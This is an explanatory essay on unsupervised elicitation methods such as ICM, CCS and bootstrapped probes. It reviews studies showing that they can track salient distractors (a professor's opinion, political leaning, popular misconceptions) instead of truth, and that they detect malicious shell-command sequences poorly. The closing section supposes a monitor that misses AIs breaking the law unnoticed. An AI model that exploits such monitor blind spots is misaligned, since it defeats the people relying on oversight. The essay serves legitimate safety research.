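Wen and colleagues built one task on which ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, filtered them so that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem as preferred. They described the task only as judging which poem was better, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had no way of learning that "better" meant "mentions the sun". ICM did no better than guessing.

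Even with accuracy at chance, ICM may well have labeled the poems coherently, rather than at random, by ordinary poetic quality, since that is presumably what the model associates with a better poem. If the sun poems were about as good as the others, those labels would match the hidden preference half the time, and nothing in the search itself would indicate a problem.

This kind of failure is fairly easy to fix. Someone who wants poems about the sun can change the claim to "Poem A mentions the sun", which would probably make the task trivial for a model of this size. The failure is more dangerous when the description already names the right concept but another concept is more salient to the model. People then get labels that are named after the concept they wanted but track the other one, and a clearer description may not help.

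### Popular mistakes

ICM can label a widely held false belief as true because such a belief can pass both of its tests. The belief is predictable because the model's training data contains many examples of people expressing it. It is also consistent, because people who hold a belief generally reject its opposite and accept claims that go with it. For example, someone who thinks lightning never strikes the same place twice will also doubt that it hits some tall buildings many times a year.

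Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, and popular opinion is wrong about 50 of them. The correct and popular labels are identical on the other 950, so the model can't tell from those examples which of the two concepts the labels describe. If the model gives each label on the remaining 50 a probability of 0.8 in the popular labeling and 0.6 in the correct one, with everything else equal, the popular labeling's mutual predictability is about 14 higher. At $\alpha = 50$, that raises its total score by about 719 points.

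The popular labeling would still be 95 percent accurate, which would look like a success on most benchmarks. But all its errors would be on claims that people get wrong, which are the ones people would want an unsupervised method for.

### Why consistency doesn't single out knowledge

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) had already raised the same objection to contrast-consistent search (CCS), the earlier method that looks for a truth-like direction in a model's activations. CCS relies on the idea that few features besides knowledge have opposite values for a statement and its negation. They proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this condition.

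Their proof is short. Let $h(q)$ be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that gives the "Yes" statement the probability $h(q)$ and the "No" statement the probability $1-h(q)$. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

$$\left[h(q) - \big(1-(1-h(q))\big)\right]^2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

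The probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is as low as it can be. A probe for letter counts reaches this minimum just as a probe for truth does. With $N$ questions there are $2^N$ such features, all with the same loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other feature, there is a new probe that predicts that feature and has the same loss. The new probe keeps the original probabilities on questions where the original prediction matches the feature, and replaces each $p$ with $1-p$ on the others. This holds provided that the loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, which the original formula did not do without a small correction.

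These theorems show that such probes exist, but training may never find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which probably can't express something like letter counts. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and conclude that the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and that feature may not be knowledge.

The tests mainly used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and movie reviews that were either positive or negative. One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The other two methods reliably separated Banana from Shed instead. CCS did so perfectly from many random starting points, but not from others.

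A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the example being tested. Instead, earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

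Changing the prompt's wording affected accuracy even without a planted feature. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and improved with an instruction to read each question literally. Choosing the better prompt may be fine, but without labels nobody would know which one it was.

### Whether mutual predictability answers the objection

ICM's consistency rules have the same weakness as the CCS loss. In a set of mirrored comparisons, deciding each pair by coin toss would break no rule. Wen and colleagues cite the critique and reply in one sentence that mutual predictability addresses it, but they report no experiment with a planted distraction.

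Mutual predictability rules out the coin tosses, because a model can't predict one random label from the others. Most of the $2^N$ features in the theorem fail for the same reason. But a feature that stands out to the model passes easily. If every text ending in "Banana" is labeled True, a base model with a hundred examples in its prompt will pick up the pattern, and these labels may be more predictable than the correct ones.

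The better defense is that ICM's labels are words with ordinary meanings. Early in the search, when the few existing labels are mostly noise, the model has to rely on what it takes "positive" or "true" to mean, and neither meaning is related to bananas. This should help much less in the Alice example, because an expert's opinion of a review is close in meaning to a correct judgment of it, and text on the internet often treats the two as the same.

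Before ICM existed, Farquhar and colleagues expected that later methods with richer consistency requirements would avoid trivial distractions such as Banana and Shed, but would still confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can simulate. If a model contained only a few truth-like features, people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

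### Tests with a competing feature

In February 2026, Callum Canavan and four coauthors, one of whom also worked on ICM, tested this worry on a wider range of methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* covers bootstrapped prompting, in which a model's own predictions become its next prompt examples, and several kinds of probe. They did not run ICM or fine-tune any model.

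The probes included CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The study also covered easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from correct labels on a simple task in the hope that it will work on a harder one. The simple task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The first set of tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Each GSM8K problem came with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and the model judged whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a feature unrelated to correctness. In one version, an unsure user mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In the others, one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, or used the past or future tense.

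The remaining tests used features that occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site, labeled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar traits.

| What the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better mathematics solution | A professor's agreement | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
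| Better mathematics solution | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Better mathematics solution | Changed tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Factual correctness (LIAR) | Political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles matched leaning better |
| Sexual explicitness (Civil Comments) | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well or better |

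The professor was right half the time, so a method that always agreed with the professor would have scored 50 percent. If a method started at 80 percent, a 10-point loss would mean that it followed the professor on about a third of the problems and used its usual judgment on the rest. Some of this deference may be sensible, because the prompt gives no reason to doubt the professor, and a person who had to judge the solutions without working through them might do the same. The result still shows that a respected opinion can override the model's own assessment.

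The political statements are stronger evidence because the prompt asked explicitly whether the statement was factually correct. Nearly every method still gave labels that matched political leaning best, as all of them correctly did when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. Part of the difficulty could be that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't know whether many of these statements are true and can only use their leaning, but the labels would be just as bad for someone using them.

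Bootstrapping did better than the probes on Civil Comments, which is mildly encouraging for ICM because bootstrapping and ICM both work through prompts. Bootstrapping failed on LIAR, as did the other methods. On the professor problems, the researchers also tried cluster normalization, which is designed to remove salient distractions from activations, but it didn't appreciably improve the results.

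### When almost every example is safe

People who want to detect malicious code usually have plenty of harmless examples and very few malicious ones, and they can't check the proportions without labels. In theory, this imbalance should badly damage probes such as CCS, which subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, before training. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true. Subtracting the averages should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

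The results on GSM8K only partly fit this argument. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did as well as on the balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. This may be because incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how wrong they look. Subtracting an average leaves the variation around it, so a mixture of obvious blunders and plausible near misses could still reveal a direction related to correctness. The study did not test this explanation.

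The other dataset has sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). Some sequences are safe, and others download and run a malicious program. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard training got above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its training data is unrelated to shell commands, so the balance of safe and malicious sequences can't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with that model on balanced data.

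Neither an AUROC of 0.75 nor one of 0.87 would be enough for a good detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector flags 5 percent of the safe sequences. It would raise 495 false alarms. It would catch about 24 of the malicious sequences with an AUROC of 0.75, and about 48 with an AUROC of 0.87.

Performance was already low on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog summary of the work, attributes this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a method that sorts them by length barely separates the two.

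ICM could have more trouble than bootstrapping when one label is rare, because bootstrapping at least puts equal numbers of each label in its prompts. For example, if two of 200 sequences are malicious, the model might predict each correct "safe" label with probability 0.98 but each correct "malicious" label with only 0.3, because nearly every example in the prompt is safe. If all 200 are labeled "safe", it might give that label a probability of 0.99 for the 198 safe sequences and 0.8 for the other two. Mutual predictability is then −6.4 for the correct labels and −2.4 for the uniform ones. The uniform labeling scores higher and breaks no consistency rule, and it is 99 percent accurate even though it misses both malicious sequences.

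Asking which of two sequences is more suspicious would keep the method from giving every example the same label, because "A is more suspicious than B" and "B is more suspicious than A" need opposite labels however rare attacks are. But if 1 percent of sequences are malicious, about 98 percent of random pairs contain two safe ones. Most comparisons would then have no useful answer, and length or style could easily determine their labels.

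### Questions without a correct answer

A good method should be less confident about such questions. To test this, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to write a question for each claim and to remove anything objectively checkable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model then supplied the scores or activations for each method.

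Ideally, correct solutions would get very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores near the middle. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics and $P$ for those on politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure of relative confidence is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

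The measure approaches 1 if the political scores all equal the average of the mathematics scores, and it equals 0.5 if the two groups have identical distributions. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the mathematics scores spread only about 22 percent more widely than the political scores. The methods were therefore about as confident on political claims with no correct answer as they were on mathematics.

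CCS and bootstrapping went wrong for different reasons. CCS had learned to separate mathematics from politics, a very salient difference in a dataset that mixes the two. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions, and Canavan and colleagues report that it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

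ICM has no label for "undecidable". Its search can reject a doubtful label, which might in principle keep undecidable claims out of the finished set. But rejection protects against claims that the model finds hard to label, and these were easy to label consistently. Once a few liberal answers are labeled True, the next one is easy to predict, so the search would readily accept it.

### How far the results apply to ICM

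The results for bootstrapping on political material probably carry over to ICM, because in both methods a base model labels an example with its own earlier labels in the prompt. If the model responds to the leaning of a political statement, ICM will propose labels based on leaning, and each new label will make the others more predictable. Recalculating the score wouldn't correct this, since the score rises with every such label. ICM could even do worse than bootstrapping, because it searches harder for a coherent set.

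Logical consistency helps little in most of these cases. In the professor problems, "the professor agrees with this solution" is true of exactly one solution in each pair, so it satisfies the same consistency rules as correctness. Fine-tuning on the finished labels would not obviously help either, because the model would learn the concept the labels already express.

The probe results are weaker evidence about ICM, particularly those on unbalanced data. Those results depend on subtracting average activations, which ICM doesn't do. The researchers also gave the probes help that a real user would lack. They chose the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, and they used golden labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true".

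Model size is the biggest uncertainty. All the tests with competing features used the 8-billion-parameter model, while most of ICM's best results came from the 70-billion-parameter one. Truth may be more salient in a larger model, as the improvement of easy-to-hard training on shell commands would suggest. A larger model may also represent in more detail what professors, voters and experts believe.

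A small experiment described in the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post came closer to ICM's own score by using a probe modeled on mutual predictability. With a Llama 2 model, the probe nearly matched supervised training on several standard datasets but failed on AG News, a collection of news articles. The commenter suspected that an odd prompt format had made the truth less salient. Although that explanation is a guess, the failure on this one dataset shows that a score like ICM's doesn't guarantee success, even without a deliberate distraction.

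Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM itself on moral judgments, but benchmarks based on majority opinion can't show what happens when the majority is wrong.

### Two partial remedies

The February study tried two ways to make unsupervised methods more robust. One combines unlabeled examples of the hard task with labeled examples of an easy one. The unlabeled examples show which concepts are salient in the hard task, and the easy labels are supposed to exclude irrelevant concepts. In the simplest version, the researchers trained a probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones.

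The other remedy is an ensemble, which combines many probes in the hope that at least one of them tracks the truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 probes, with either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. One way of combining them was by consensus. The ensemble added probes one at a time, keeping each as it was if its labels matched the ensemble's on more than half the training examples and reversing it otherwise. This stops the probes from canceling one another out, but it may also reinforce the original problem, because a feature that affects many probes will dominate the vote, and the most salient feature is likely to affect the most probes.

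Easy labels offer another way to weight an ensemble, which brings the two remedies together. Each probe gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$$

where the AUROC is its score on the easy task. A probe at 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Even so, if an ensemble had one probe at 0.9 and 127 at 0.5, the good probe would have only about 30 percent of the total weight.

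Both ideas helped in some cases. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning, but they made the corresponding mistake on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, one such ensemble weighted by easy labels was worse than other methods at the mathematics. No method reliably did well across all the tests.

Even with better weighting, easy labels wouldn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for popular belief. Nearly everyone agrees on which of two numbers is larger, so both probes would get a perfect score on that task. Telling them apart requires questions that people often get wrong but whose answers are known, such as questions about well-documented misconceptions. Even then, the distinction would have to generalize to errors nobody has discovered yet. In the comments on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues,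 one of the researchers said that training on easy examples doesn't work very well in practice when the hard data is different enough.

Unbalanced data might have a simpler fix. Developers could roughly label the examples with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and use those labels to draw a more balanced training set. The researchers suggest this but did not test it, and they note that the rough labels could also reflect a salient distraction or be overconfident on questions with no answer.

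### Failure without a warning

The researchers found all of these failures because they had golden labels. A developer using ICM for its intended purpose would have only ICM's labels, their score and the number of contradictions, and labels that recorded political leaning could do well on both measures.

Reading a sample of the labels would catch some mistakes. Anyone who read twenty labeled political claims would probably notice that all the liberal ones were labeled True. But this works only if the reader can see the feature that the labels follow and recognize it as irrelevant. A reader who shares a popular misconception would approve the wrong labels that match it and might change correct ones.

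Canavan and colleagues recommend that developers test a method beforehand on data with known answers and deliberately difficult conditions. They warn that even a method that passes could fail on a real task because of some feature no test included. Their example is a system for catching AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. If its labels depended on the length of an AI's actions instead of their legality, it would still flag some actions and pass others, and the people relying on it might learn of the mistake only after serious harm.
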